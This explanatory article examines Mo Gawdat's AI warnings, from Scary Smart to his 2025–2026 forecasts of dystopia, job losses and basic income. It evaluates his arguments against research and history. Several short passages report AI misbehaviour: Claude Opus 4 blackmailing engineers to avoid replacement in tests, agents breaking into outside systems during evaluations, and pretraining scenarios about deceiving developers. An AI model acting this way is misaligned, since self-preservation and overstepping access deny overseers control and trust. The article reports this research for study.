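# Mo Gawdat's AI warnings and dated predictions

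## Who is Mo Gawdat, and what did Scary Smart argue?

Mo Gawdat is an Egyptian author and former technology executive who warns about artificial intelligence (AI). Until 2018 he was chief business officer of Google X, Google's laboratory for its most speculative projects. His book *Scary Smart* (2021) warns that AI will outgrow human control but argues that ordinary people can still influence what it comes to value. After ChatGPT launched in late 2022, he brought his case to a mass audience through podcasts. He has since given up part of his hope, and in 2025 he said that a period of dystopia had become unavoidable.

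### Career

Gawdat started at IBM Egypt as a systems engineer and later sold to government clients. He worked for NCR in Abu Dhabi and then spent seven and a half years at Microsoft, where his last role was head of the communications sector for emerging markets, according to *Mo Gawdat*, a speaker biography from the Barcelona cultural centre CCCB. He joined Google in 2007 to build its business in emerging markets, moved to Google X in 2013 and left in February 2018.

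Gawdat led business strategy, planning, sales, business development and partnerships at Google X, according to Community of Writers' *Mo Gawdat*. Such a job gives a close view of what a laboratory is building, what it costs and how quickly the demonstrations improve. For example, Gawdat attended an early confidential briefing where Demis Hassabis of DeepMind showed a program mastering Atari games. But other people design and train such systems, so his testimony is most useful on how companies compete and least useful on how neural networks work. He says he wrote code into his fifties, but he can be imprecise about how AI systems learn. In Diary of CEO's *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!*, the June 2023 podcast episode that made him widely known, he described a "maker" program that produces random code and a "teacher" program that keeps the best of it. That is roughly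 how evolutionary search works, but the networks behind ChatGPT learn by gradient descent, which measures the error on a batch of examples and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce it.

### The yellow ball

Gawdat traces his alarm to robot arms at Google X that were learning to pick up children's toys. He told the story most fully in a 2021 interview with Hugo Rifkind for *The Times*. In that account, the arms fumbled for weeks before one picked up a yellow ball and held it up to the camera. The next day all the arms could do it, and two days later they could pick up anything. In his 2023 version, the first success came on a Friday after lunch, and by Monday morning every arm was picking up every yellow ball. The speed frightened him, and so did the fact that nobody had programmed the grasp.

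Google engineers described what was probably the same programme in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016). They ran between 6 and 14 arms at a time over bins of household and office objects. A neural network took the camera image and a proposed movement, and estimated the chance that the movement would end in a successful grasp. The software sampled 64 possible movements, narrowed them down over three rounds and carried out the best one. It repeated this with a new image two to five times a second to correct errors. Every attempt, successful or not, became training data for one network that all the arms shared.

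The arms improved gradually as the network trained on more data. Arms moving at random failed on 70 to 90% of attempts. A network trained on roughly the first eighth of the data failed on 47.5% of its first 30 attempts to remove unfamiliar objects from a bin. The failure rate fell to 36.7% with a quarter of the data, 25% with half, and 17.5% with the full set of more than 800,000 attempts made over two months.

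Part of Gawdat's story fits this well. *Deep Learning for Robots* (Levine, 2016), the company's public account, says the team retrained the network on each day's attempts and loaded it onto the arms the following day, though the paper reports only four updates in all. Either way, a whole room of arms could have improved between a Friday and a Monday. But the improvement came from hundreds of thousands of attempts, mostly failures at first, and not from one arm's lucky success teaching the others. Nor could the arms pick up everything, since the finished system still failed about one time in six. Levine put the total practice at some 3,000 robot-hours, about four months for a single arm working round the clock. In *Everyday robots are (slowly) leaving the lab*, Hans Peter Brøndmo (2021) also gave four months as the time needed to reach a 75% success rate on a simple grasp.

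The arms also turned out to be a poor guide to the pace of robotics. Brøndmo, who ran the robot work at X, had warned in 2017 that for many uses the final answer "could be decades away". Axios' *The slow road to smart robots* (2024) recounts that Alphabet, Google's parent company, closed his project in 2023 after seven years. Google's newest robot models can control a humanoid from its feet to its fingertips but are still slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* (July 2026). Gawdat drew a broader lesson, that machines would pick up skills nobody had coded and pass them to every copy at once, which has proved far truer of language models than of robots.

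Gawdat has given two reasons for leaving Google. In 2023 he said of the yellow ball, "This is when I decided to leave." His published biography says he left to devote his life to One Billion Happy, a campaign in memory of his son to make a billion people happier, and BrightVibes' *#OneBillionHappy* gives the same reason without mentioning AI. PRWeb's *#onebillionhappy* (2018), a press release from the month after his departure, gives the campaign as his purpose but also says he left "to Guide the Impact of Artificial Intelligence". In it he says that machines learn from the values they observe, so he was already concerned about AI around the time he left. It is harder to know whether he decided to leave when he saw the ball. An interviewer who had read the book placed that scene in 2016, which would leave about two years between the decision and the departure.

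### The three inevitables

Gawdat's argument uses two terms from the AI debate, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the singularity. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all mental work. Gawdat predicts when it will arrive but doesn't define it consistently. In 2022 he expected that by 2029 a machine would do everything better than people, while in 2023 he described AGI as one or several brains each "massively more intelligent than humans", a much higher standard. The singularity is the point at which machines become so much smarter than people that nobody can foresee what follows. Gawdat compares it to the edge of a black hole, beyond which physicists cannot be sure that the known laws of physics still apply.

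In *Scary Smart*, Gawdat bases his argument on what he calls the three inevitables: AI will happen, it will become far smarter than humans, and bad things will happen.

Gawdat derives the claim that AI will happen from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. In Walker & Dunlop's *Mo Gawdat*, a 2022 interview that goes through the book step by step, he says that if Google develops AI then Meta must, and if China does then America must. No side trusts the others to stop, so none stops. This explains well why a single company will not halt alone, but it does not show that governments could never agree on limits and check them. Gawdat replies that a treaty would fail because anyone can learn to code an AI in a week and release it, or, in the 2023 version, because of a 14-year-old in a garage.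 This argument is much weaker, because training even a small research model of the kind described below takes about 20,000 hours of computing on a top-end Nvidia chip, and leading models need far more.

Gawdat relies on Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist, and on repeated doubling to argue that AI will far outsmart humans. His favourite example is the project to sequence the human genome, which had covered 1% after seven years. Critics expected it to need centuries more, but Kurzweil said it was nearly done because seven more doublings would take 1% past 100%. By the same reasoning, he expected machines to be a billion times smarter than people by 2045. Gawdat's date is 2049, as given on the official page for *Scary Smart*, though he misremembered it as 2045 on the 2023 podcast.

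A billionfold increase is about thirty doublings. If machines matched human intelligence in 2029, their intelligence would have to double every eight months to be a billion times greater by 2049. Moore's law, which Gawdat cites as the best-known case of such growth, has computing power doubling every 18 months, and at that rate thirty doublings take 45 years. His prediction therefore requires growth to accelerate, which he says it will, with quantum computing as a possible further jump. There is also no agreed unit for measuring such an increase in intelligence, so the number mainly conveys a vast gap, which Gawdat compares to the one between Einstein and a fly.

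The bad things Gawdat expects are mainly job losses and harm from the uses of AI that he says get most of the money, which he lists as "selling, gambling, spying and killing". On the 2023 podcast he put the chance of machines hunting people in the streets at zero, saying that people armed with AI would do the damage first.

Gawdat has little faith in engineers' plans to keep control of AI, such as confining it, limiting its abilities or testing it in a simulation. He argues that nobody can control something a billion times smarter than themselves. He draws on Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who doubted that anyone could make sure the machines would have our best interests in mind. Gawdat thinks regulation can work only until machines overtake us, and that after that it would be like regulating an angry teenager. His argument is weak on timing, because people choose how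 to train a system and what to connect it to well before any such gap in intelligence opens, and his own remedy depends on early influence lasting.

Towards the end of the book, Gawdat adds a fourth inevitable, which is the basis for his optimism. He argues that creating out of abundance is smarter than creating out of scarcity, so a sufficiently intelligent machine will see no point in destroying anything. In his example, people protect a village from a tiger by killing the tiger, while life, which he regards as the most intelligent thing on the planet, produces more gazelles so that the tiger eats elsewhere. He believes machines will eventually be intelligent in the way that life is, and will want humans around as part of the abundance.

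This is the weakest step in the book's argument. The solution in the gazelle example harms the gazelles. Gawdat also concedes in the same podcast that some intelligent people do not care what they destroy, which he attributes to their values, not their intelligence. If so, more intelligence alone does not guarantee good behavior, which depends on where the values come from.

### Good parents

Gawdat argues that AI gets its values from us. He compares it to the infant Superman, who became a hero because his adoptive parents taught him to protect and serve, not because of his powers. He says AI also learns from what it observes, and at present it observes people insulting each other under Donald Trump's tweets. On the 2023 podcast he said that, by his calculation, it would be enough for 1% of people to behave as good parents. A year earlier he had said one or two percent. He did not show how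 he reached the figure on either occasion. By good parenting he means being civil online, refusing to click on what one disapproves of, and thanking Siri. He worries about the machines' "teenage" phase, when they are strong enough to resist control but not yet wise enough to prefer abundance.

Gawdat said in 2022 that after launch neither the developer nor the regulator has any influence, only the data that users supply. This is closer to how the recommendation engines he had in mind work than to how a language model gets its values. Instagram's engine, for example, filled his feed with young girls playing music after he had liked one guitar video. A company first trains a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which is called pretraining. In post-training, it trains the model further on conversations, instructions and preference judgements that its staff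 have selected. Once the model is on sale, an ordinary chat does not alter it. The company may later use some chats as training data, but it decides which ones, and any single user's share is tiny.

Gawdat has more support on pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether text about AI changes how an AI behaves. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two with added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations. They then gave each version thousands of scenarios and a choice between an acceptable action and a harmful but tempting one, such as deceiving its developers to preserve its own goals.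 Some scenarios resembled the added documents, and others came from textbooks that hadn't been used to create those documents.

| Training text | Harmful choices, scenarios like those in the documents | Harmful choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

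The effect weakened after post-training but did not disappear. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding good examples also had a much larger effect than removing bad ones, which is close to what Gawdat hoped his small minority could achieve.

The resemblance between Gawdat's 1% of people and the researchers' 1% of text is a coincidence, though. The text came to about 5.5 billion tokens, or word fragments, which 1% of humanity could produce by writing about fifty words each. But the experiment did not test the effect of people being kind to each other, which is what Gawdat asks for. Other AI models wrote the documents, which showed AI systems making sound decisions, and the researchers added them.

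Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reached a similar view from testing a commercial model. In tests set in a fictional company, Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being replaced. The Next Web (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers traced this to internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. Earlier models resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of test runs, but models since Claude Haiku 4.5 never do, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*. Anthropic found that it helped to train models on documents about its principles for Claude and on stories, again chosen by the developer, of AIs behaving admirably.

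It is less certain how long such lessons last. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), an attempt to instil compassion through documents, addresses the concern that later training would erase the values. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether the effects survive different kinds of post-training. Gawdat was right that examples shape a machine's conduct, and early in telling a general audience so, but he was wrong to put users in charge of those examples.

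### Sentience and the reviews

When Gawdat calls AI systems children, he means it more literally than most readers would expect. "I think they're alive," he said in 2023. He credits them with free will and a deep level of consciousness, which he defines as awareness of oneself and one's surroundings, and he told Rifkind that we see more consciousness in AI than in ourselves. He also argues from definitions that machines can have emotions. Fear, he says, is the judgement that a future moment is less safe than the present one, and a machine that can work out that a tidal wave will destroy its data centre can make that judgement. He thought machines would do so very soon, and would eventually feel more emotions than humans do.

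These definitions leave out feeling. A flood-warning system also calculates that the near future is less safe than the present, but nobody thinks it is afraid. In the same episode, Gawdat called ChatGPT "not a very intelligent machine" that simply predicts the next word, which seems inconsistent with a deep level of consciousness. His remedy does not depend on the claim that AI has feelings, because the training experiments give the same results either way.

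Reviewers mostly liked the book. It was a *Sunday Times* business book of the year, and the reviewer for the magazine of the IET, a British engineering institution, thought Gawdat well placed to ask what would stop AI from swatting people as Einstein might swat flies. On Goodreads, a reader review site, nearly two thirds of about 3,300 ratings are four or five stars. Reviewing the book on his own site, the software developer Bradley Wogsland (2023) enjoyed its optimism but found the parenting analogy naive. He thought Gawdat badly underestimated how far AI would compete with people for resources, and asked why a child vastly stronger than its parents should turn out well just because they were good. The advice to love the machines reminded him of the end of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

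Rifkind liked Gawdat, came away believing in the threat, and called himself "half-convinced". He thought the idea that a pebble is conscious of gravity was "sort of bollocks", but doubted it mattered, since AI would behave as if it were conscious anyway. His main objection was to the remedy. Gawdat had already ruled out a change of course by the few thousand people who direct AI, so Rifkind asked why changing everybody else would be any easier. Gawdat replied that it wouldn't be, but that it was "the only way".

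## How did his warning become a forecast of fifteen years of dystopia?

Gawdat changed his mind in public, mostly in conversation with Steven Bartlett, the British entrepreneur who hosts the podcast Diary of a CEO. In June 2023 he warned on the show that AI could go badly wrong. When he returned in August 2025, he said it would, and predicted when the trouble would start and how long it would last.

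### June 2023: an open outcome

In the 2023 episode, Gawdat called AI the most existential challenge humanity would ever face, "bigger than climate change", and said it would reshape the world in 2025 or 2026, not in 2040. When Bartlett asked whether this was an emergency, Gawdat said he preferred "an urgency", because panic would repeat the mistakes of the Covid pandemic. But he thought people should protest in the streets, and he advised those without children to wait a couple of years before having any.

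*Scary Smart* begins with a scene set in 2055, in which Gawdat and the reader sit in the middle of nowhere, either hiding from the machines or at leisure because machines do the work. In 2023 he also brought this pivotal moment forward by eighteen years, to 2037, without giving a calculation. He still did not know which version of the scene would come true.

Gawdat described two ways in which machines might destroy humanity without any human villain. A machine might remove oxygen from the air to stop its circuits rusting, or clear the residents out of New York to make room for data centres. As with killer robots in the streets, he put the chance of either at zero, "at least not in the next 50, 60, 100 years". But even if people armed with AI do the damage first, machines could still do it later. Zero is also hard to reconcile with his view that nobody can see past the singularity.

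Gawdat described several hopeful outcomes. AI might become so advanced that it ignored humanity and left the planet, an idea he took from the computer scientist Hugo de Garis. An economic crash or a natural disaster might slow AI development. Or people might become good parents to the machines, which he called the only way to create a better future. He also wanted governments to tax AI-powered businesses at 98%, partly to slow them down. In giving this advice, he assumed that people could still change the course of events.

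### August 2025: two changes of mind

Two years later Gawdat told Bartlett that his position had changed in two ways. First, he no longer thought people would avoid a bad period. "There's no escaping that," he said of a short-term dystopia, according to The Singju Post's transcript, *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025). He defined dystopia loosely, as adverse circumstances that might escalate beyond our control.

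Second, he had begun to build AI himself. His start-up, Emma Love, uses AI to help people find partners and then guides them through the relationship. He hopes that AI will learn from such work what people want, and will remember it when it is in charge. This is his parenting argument again, now applied to his own work as a developer. Developers do influence what a model learns, but he agreed with Bartlett that only five or six companies make the leading language models, and a dating start-up has little say over how those companies train them.

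Gawdat thought people could avoid a dystopia but doubted that they would act in time. In the same interview he said it was "completely within our hands" to change how people use AI, and that utopia could come immediately if they kept their worst behaviour in check. He asked governments to build a "CERN of AI", modelled on the European physics laboratory where many countries share the work and results. When Bartlett pointed out that earlier generations had probably predicted ruin from the tractor, Gawdat replied, "It could be. I'm begging that I'm wrong."

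He blames people, not machines, for the dystopia he predicts. He says AI will magnify "the evil that men can do", as a car magnifies how fast a person can travel. He made the same case on the podcast WhyLead, where he described intelligence as an energy with no polarity and said early users will apply it to a system that already benefits very few.

Events in 2026 complicate this view. METR (August 2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic (September 2026) disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that Claude models broke into outside systems during other tests. People had failed to contain the tests, but Anthropic also judged its models' behaviour misaligned.

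### When does the dystopia start and end?

Gawdat said he counted the dystopia "exactly as 12 to 15 years". He said signs of it had appeared in 2024 and would escalate in 2026, and that a clear slide would follow in 2027. He did not say which year the count begins, and later in the episode he gave a slightly different estimate of when utopia would arrive.

| Method of counting | End of the dystopia |
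|---|---|
| 12 to 15 years from the interview in August 2025 | 2037 to 2040 |
| 12 to 15 years from the slide in 2027 | 2039 to 2042 |
| Utopia 10 to 15 years after the interview | 2035 to 2040 |

Counting from the interview fits his words best, because he spoke of "the next 12 to 15 years" and said the dystopia had already started. The host of an undated interview for Info-Tech Research Group also introduced him as believing we are in a dystopia now. On that count, the worst could be over by 2037. In 2023, he had expected 2037 to determine whether the future would be good or bad.

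When Bartlett asked why the slide would come in 2027, Gawdat pointed to the money made from war. He said that the largest fortunes come from lending and that war is the biggest reason to lend. He put the world's military spending at $2.71 trillion in 2024 and US spending at about $1 trillion a year. Weapons lose their accounting value over 10 to 30 years. Gawdat estimated, with an AI assistant he calls Trixie, that the current American arsenal cost $24 trillion to $26 trillion. He concluded that many of today's wars are a way to get rid of old weapons so that armies can replace them. Bartlett suggested that leaders fight more for status than for money, and Gawdat did not object.

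None of this explains why things should get worse in 2027 rather than in 2024 or 2031. Replacing $25 trillion of weapons would cost about $0.8 trillion a year if they lasted 30 years, and $2.5 trillion a year if they lasted 10, which is more than double the American military budget as he gave it. Either way, the cost arises every year, so it might help to explain why wars keep happening, but not why they would worsen in a particular year. Armies can also scrap old weapons without firing them.

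Gawdat cited world politics as his reason for choosing 2027, though he could have cited an AI milestone, since he expected AGI by 2026 at the latest. His date is therefore better read as "soon" than as the result of a calculation. He gave even less support for the 12 to 15 years. He thinks the dystopia ends when leaders hand their decisions over to AI, so its length depends on how long that takes, which he did not estimate.

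### FACE RIPS

Gawdat uses the acronym FACE RIPS for the parts of life he expects to change: freedom, accountability, human connection and equality, economics, reality, innovation and business, and power. Nothing in his list corresponds to the final S.

Power comes last, but it drives many of the other changes. Gawdat expects technology to both concentrate and spread power, with a few companies and states owning the most capable AI while small groups gain cheap weapons. His example is the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that used $3,000 drones against ships and aircraft worth hundreds of millions of dollars. He argues that those at the top will no longer know where the next threat is coming from and will respond with surveillance and forced compliance.

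Gawdat predicts that people will then lose freedom. He said his bank stops his account every six weeks and asks for another document, which he attributes to his ethnicity, and he expected questions at the American border about what he had said on the podcast. He also worries that someone who lets an AI assistant book all their flights may not notice when it picks an airline because another party earns more from the sale.

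He called accountability the problem with our world today. He said nobody can make AI developers explain or stop what they are doing, or hold political leaders to account. His examples were Donald Trump imposing tariffs without consulting Congress, and wars that continue despite findings of war crimes. On economics, he expects the owners of AI to become vastly rich while almost everyone else depends on universal basic income (UBI), a regular state payment to everyone. He expects the owners would be tempted to cut those payments.

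He did not explain the other letters one by one, but some of his other remarks relate to them. On connection, he said in 2023 that some people would come to prefer artificial partners to human ones. On equality, he argued in 2025 that once everyone can borrow 4,000 IQ points from a machine, a natural lead of 30 points won't matter. IQ ranks people against each other, so nobody can add points this way, but differences in talent could well matter less if everyone had the same powerful assistant. On innovation and business, he expects AI to outperform even chief executives.

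Gawdat imagined governments putting sedated people in rooms of one metre by three, where they would wear headsets and live in virtual worlds for 23 hours a day. He called this "the most humane way of handling UBI", provided that nobody forced people into it.

Much of his evidence concerns the present, and some of it has little to do with AI. Banks delayed customers and presidents tested the limits of their powers long before ChatGPT. If the dystopia has already started, the slide in 2027 must mean that things get noticeably worse. But Gawdat gave no measure for any of the letters in his acronym, so someone who already shares his view could find confirmation in almost any year's news.

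### The second dilemma

Gawdat expects AI to pass through two eras. In the first, augmented intelligence, people use AI but still make the decisions. He places the dystopia in this era because superintelligent machines will be "reporting to stupid leaders". In the second, machine mastery, AI does the job with no human involved.

In Gawdat's account, competition moves the world from one era to the next. He now calls the race to build AI, the first of his "inevitables", the first dilemma. The second comes when the same rivalry forces leaders to let AI decide for them. If China hands its arsenal to AI, he argues, America has to do the same or lose its advantage. He expects leaders to delegate to keep their power, and to lose it as a result. Fortune (2025) mentioned the replacement of "evil" government leaders alongside the threat to ordinary jobs, but Gawdat sees their replacement as the hopeful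 part, because he does not believe that people will remove such leaders themselves.

People do give up decisions in this way. Gawdat recalls that when Google's software requested another server somewhere, the staff installed it without checking. But Google still decided what the servers were for. Similarly, a general could let a machine select every target while still deciding who the enemy was.

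Bartlett also suggested that the country that came out on top would be the one that told its AI to dominate others and grab resources. Gawdat agreed that this would happen in the first era and said it was why he predicted a dystopia. He thinks AIs will later stop seeing themselves as Chinese or American, and the world will end up with one brain. He did not explain how systems built to beat each other would merge.

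In 2023, Gawdat said that a country might start a war simply on learning that its enemy had handed its nuclear arsenal to a machine. By 2025 he presented such a handover as the way out of the dystopia, but he did not say how the world would get through it safely.

### The minimum energy principle

A handover would end the dystopia only if the AI in charge treated people well. Gawdat told Bartlett that "AI, by definition, will have our best interest in mind," because of what he calls the minimum energy principle. He starts with entropy, which he describes as the universe's tendency to break down. A dropped mug smashes and does not reassemble itself, and an untended garden turns into a jungle. Intelligence brings order to this chaos, he argues, and more intelligent beings waste less in doing so. Someone who can build a business for $200,000 will not spend a million. A superintelligent AI would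 therefore not destroy ecosystems or kill a million people, because that would waste energy, explosives, money and people.

The physics does not support this conclusion. Under the minimum energy principle in thermodynamics, a closed system whose entropy and volume stay fixed settles into its state of lowest internal energy, much as a ball stops at the bottom of a bowl. The principle describes physical systems, not choices or morals. Intelligence also doesn't reliably reduce energy use, since modern people use far more energy than their ancestors did. The garden is an awkward example for Gawdat too, because the jungle contains more life and the gardener keeps order by killing plants.

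The larger gap is that efficiency means getting what one wants with less waste, which leaves open what one should want. How much a business costs to build doesn't determine whether it should exist. Someone who values a million people would consider killing them a waste, but an efficient killer with other aims would only look for a method that used fewer resources.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at finding the means to an end. If the thesis is true, intelligence alone does not make an AI kind, though it does not follow that AI will be hostile. Bostrom also argued that resources help with nearly any goal, which gives an efficient machine a reason to acquire more of them. Gawdat himself gave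 a good example in 2023 of a machine that cuts waste by removing oxygen to stop its circuits rusting, which kills everyone.

Bartlett independently raised a similar objection, asking whether an efficient AI would want people to burden health services or have children. Gawdat accepted the point about services and added that the AI would not let Bartlett fly back and forth between London and California. On children, he relied on his book's case for abundance, which does not treat more life as a drawback. That case is in tension with a principle based on using less.

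Gawdat's better reply is that war destroys things both sides could have shared. Two machines that understood each other's strength might see this sooner than human leaders do, and in 2023 he imagined them settling a conflict in a microsecond. This is a good reason to expect fewer wars between powerful AIs, if each can trust the other to keep a bargain. It gives much less reassurance to people who have nothing to bargain with, and everyone could be in that position in the era of machine mastery.

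He also believes that a superintelligent AI told to wipe out most of humanity would eventually recognise this as "the wrong objective", as any smart person would. Some philosophers think that moral truths exist and that a good enough reasoner could discover them. But the machine would also have to care about what it had discovered, and people often know something is wrong and do it anyway.

The training experiment by Tice and colleagues also counts against him, because models of the same size behaved very differently depending on the stories about AI in their training data. Those models were small, and much more capable ones might behave differently. But Gawdat also acts as though values need teaching. He says he is building Emma Love to help the AIs that will be in charge understand what humans want, which would hardly be necessary if intelligence alone made them kind.

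### What he said in 2026

Gawdat returned to Bartlett's podcast on 1 June 2026. According to the programme notes for The Diary Of CEO's *Tech Whistleblower* (2026), he said that AGI had already arrived and that the people in charge of AI were more dangerous than the technology. The full title included a warning that listeners had only three years left, which would mean until 2029, although producers often choose such titles.

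In a September talk in Barcelona at Info-Tech LIVE, a conference for technology managers, he said the world would be unrecognisable by the end of 2027, the Greek site Techblog (2026) reported. He had kept the year from his 2025 forecast but gave a different reason. He predicted an explosion of AI agents within a few months, or a year at most. The most important would be teams of 20 or even 1,000 agents working on one problem for days or weeks, which he equated with decades of human research. Their most critical problem would be how to improve AI itself. He had told Bartlett in 2025 that self-improving AI concerned him more than AGI, but he had not used it to explain the date.

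Agents are a better reason to expect rapid change in 2027 than the depreciation of weapons, because their abilities are improving quickly and measurably. Gawdat said most people had noticed so little because those who work in AI are about a year ahead of everyone else. He expected the public to catch up when the software becomes easier to use, as it did when computers moved from DOS, with its typed commands, to Windows and the Mac. That change took much longer than a year. DOS appeared in 1981, the Mac in 1984, and Windows became a mass success only in 1990. "Unrecognisable" is also a matter of opinion, and it does not have to mean dystopian.

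He sounded more hopeful at a business summit in Baku, held on 30 November and 1 December. "We have the possibility to create the ultimate abundance," he said, according to The Astana Times' *Mo Gawdat Calls for Rethinking Education in Age of AI* (2026). He wanted schools to set some tasks without AI, then much harder ones with it, and finally problems that nobody has solved. The newspaper reported no dates and no mention of a dystopia, but this is weak evidence that he had changed his mind again, because he was answering questions about education and the economy. He still thought the main obstacle was human, because those who run the existing system have little reason to change it.

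## What does he say about jobs, chief executives and basic income, and is it happening?

Gawdat's forecasts about work have grown harsher along with his general outlook. In June 2023 he told Diary of a CEO that AI itself would not take people's jobs, but "a person using AI will take your job." He expected some workers to learn the tools within a couple of years and do the work of ten who had not. He was sure mass job losses were coming but not when, saying "It may take a year. It may take seven."

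When Bartlett suggested in August 2025 that technology would create new jobs, Gawdat called the idea "absolute crap". Asked how he could be so sure, he said he was not sure about anything, but believed it was "100% crap". He expected 10 to 50% of the people in some occupations to be out of work, naming software developers, graphic designers, online marketers and assistants, but he set no date. For designers, that range covers everything from a bad recession to the collapse of the profession. He exempted jobs built on human contact and, for a while, the best people in any trade.

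He expected manual jobs to last longer. He said robots could replace human strength in three to five years, though later in The Singju Post's transcript he says four to five. Manufacturers would then need a long time to build enough robots, so he recommended plumbing as a job for the next five to ten years. He blamed the delay on engineers who insist on making robots look human.

According to a published summary of a June 2026 episode of The Diary Of A CEO, Gawdat expected severe losses in entry-level jobs by 2027. He expected up to 30% of jobs in sectors such as call centres and graphic design to vanish by 2028, and robots to widely replace manual workers by 2030. In 2025 he had expected robots just to become good enough by about 2030, so the last date seems to leave out the time needed to manufacture them.

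The same summary compares the 2028 losses to the Great Recession, when the United States lost about 8.7 million jobs. Customer service employs roughly 2.8 million Americans and graphic design about a quarter of a million. Losing 30% of both would eliminate about 900,000 jobs, so the comparison would hold only if many other occupations also lost jobs.

### Coal, accountants and the two stages

Gawdat's two eras help explain why his 2025 warning was harsher than his 2023 one. In the era of augmented intelligence, each worker gets more done. He gave the example of Bartlett's three assistants, who will have time to greet guests and look after Bartlett's sick dog once AI handles the flights and the diary, but Bartlett may need only two of them. A call centre might manage with 1,800 people instead of 2,000, a figure he admitted making up. In the era of machine mastery, no human is involved in the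 work, so being good with AI tools no longer protects anyone's job.

In the first era, the number of jobs depends on demand. If each worker produces twice as much, an employer needs half the staff to make the same amount, but the same staff if customers buy twice as much. Bartlett gave the example of coal, saying people once feared that cheaper coal would ruin the industry, but railways created new uses for it and the industry boomed. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Bartlett thought the same might happen with software, where each program would take less labour but people would make far more programs.

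Gawdat challenged Bartlett to name one job that neither an AI nor a robot could do. Bartlett offered his girlfriend's breathwork retreats, and Gawdat agreed that demand for human connection would grow. But he asked how many such jobs there were compared with jobs in accountancy, and who paid for the retreats. The customers are people with wages, perhaps many of them accountants, who would stop coming if they lost their jobs.

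His challenge exposes a weakness in the coal comparison. Growing demand for coal gave work to more than a million British miners by 1920 because the mines needed people to dig. If AI can also write all the extra software, demand for software can soar without creating work for more programmers. But jobs can survive even if machines could do them. As long as computing power is scarce, people can earn something, though perhaps not much, by doing work that isn't worth using that power on.

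The point about wages is less convincing. The money a firm saves on accountants goes to its owners, or to its customers through lower prices, and they spend or invest it. The retreats may well close, because one rich owner will not book as many places as forty accountants would. But total demand need not collapse just because different people are doing the buying.

Gawdat did see a gentler possibility, in which everyone keeps a job, AI does 60% of the work and people work ten hours a week. Bartlett objected that the most ruthless company or country would win, an argument Gawdat himself makes about the AI race.

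### Three people instead of 350

Gawdat's main evidence is his own company, Emma Love. In 2025 he said that it consisted of himself, one or two engineers (his wording is ambiguous) and many AIs, and "would have been 350 developers in the past". In September 2026, according to Techblog, he said that he would have needed about 400 engineers and four years if he had started in 2022. He said that he now messages his engineer in the morning to ask for a new feature, and the feature is often online before the engineer replies.

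The figure of 400 engineers is a guess, since nobody built the app that way, and it isn't very plausible. At $150,000 a year each, 400 engineers would cost $240 million over four years. Gawdat put the company's value at $100 million shortly before its planned launch on 1 October, so an investor would have been foolish to pay for such a team. Small teams also built very large consumer apps long before ChatGPT. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in 2012.

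His experience is decent evidence that a few people can now build software much faster, but it doesn't show that 350 developers lost their jobs. If the company would have been too expensive to start in 2022, AI has created two or three jobs there and destroyed none, as we would expect from Bartlett's coal argument.

### Chief executives

Gawdat attracted press attention by saying that chief executives are celebrating the savings from replacing staff without noticing that AI will replace them too. Burleigh (2025) quoted the remark in *AI is gutting workforces* but did not mention that Gawdat had credited it in the interview to Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI risk. Gawdat recalled Tegmark laughing out loud while saying it, then added, apparently speaking for himself, that AI would one day replace most incompetent chief executives.

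If AGI is better than people at everything, it will also be better at running companies, and competent executives will be no safer in their jobs than incompetent ones. Boards will decide whether to replace them, and boards have often kept bad leaders when better ones were available. According to the 2026 summary, organisations remain hesitant to replace their own leaders. Techblog reports that Gawdat has given AI the posts of marketing chief and chief of staff at Emma Love, but does not mention an AI chief executive.

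### Labour arbitrage and basic income

Gawdat thinks capitalism depends on what he calls labour arbitrage: paying a worker a dollar and selling the result for two. He says this holds even when materials and machines are counted, because other workers produced them on the same terms. Once AI and robots can do people's mental and physical work, owners no longer need to hire anyone. But people without wages cannot buy what the machines make, so governments tax the owners and pay everybody a universal basic income (UBI). The owners then resent supporting people who produce nothing for them, and push the payments down. Gawdat imagined UBI being cut three weeks after people started receiving it.

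This resembles Karl Marx's theory that profit comes from unpaid labour, which implies that a fully automated firm would make no profit to tax. But owners also profit from controlling things that others need and can't easily copy. Gawdat relies on this when he compares AI platforms to farmland and asks who will own the "digital soil". His fear about UBI depends only on this part of the argument, because people whose work nobody needs can't put pressure on owners by striking.

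People without jobs can still vote. Retired people don't work either, yet governments keep paying their pensions. Alaska is a closer parallel, because since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the payment to help close a budget gap, which left $1,022 per person. In 2018 voters elected a governor who had promised larger dividends, but the 2025 payment was only $1,000. Gawdat is right that such payments can shrink, but Alaska's have lasted for more than forty years.

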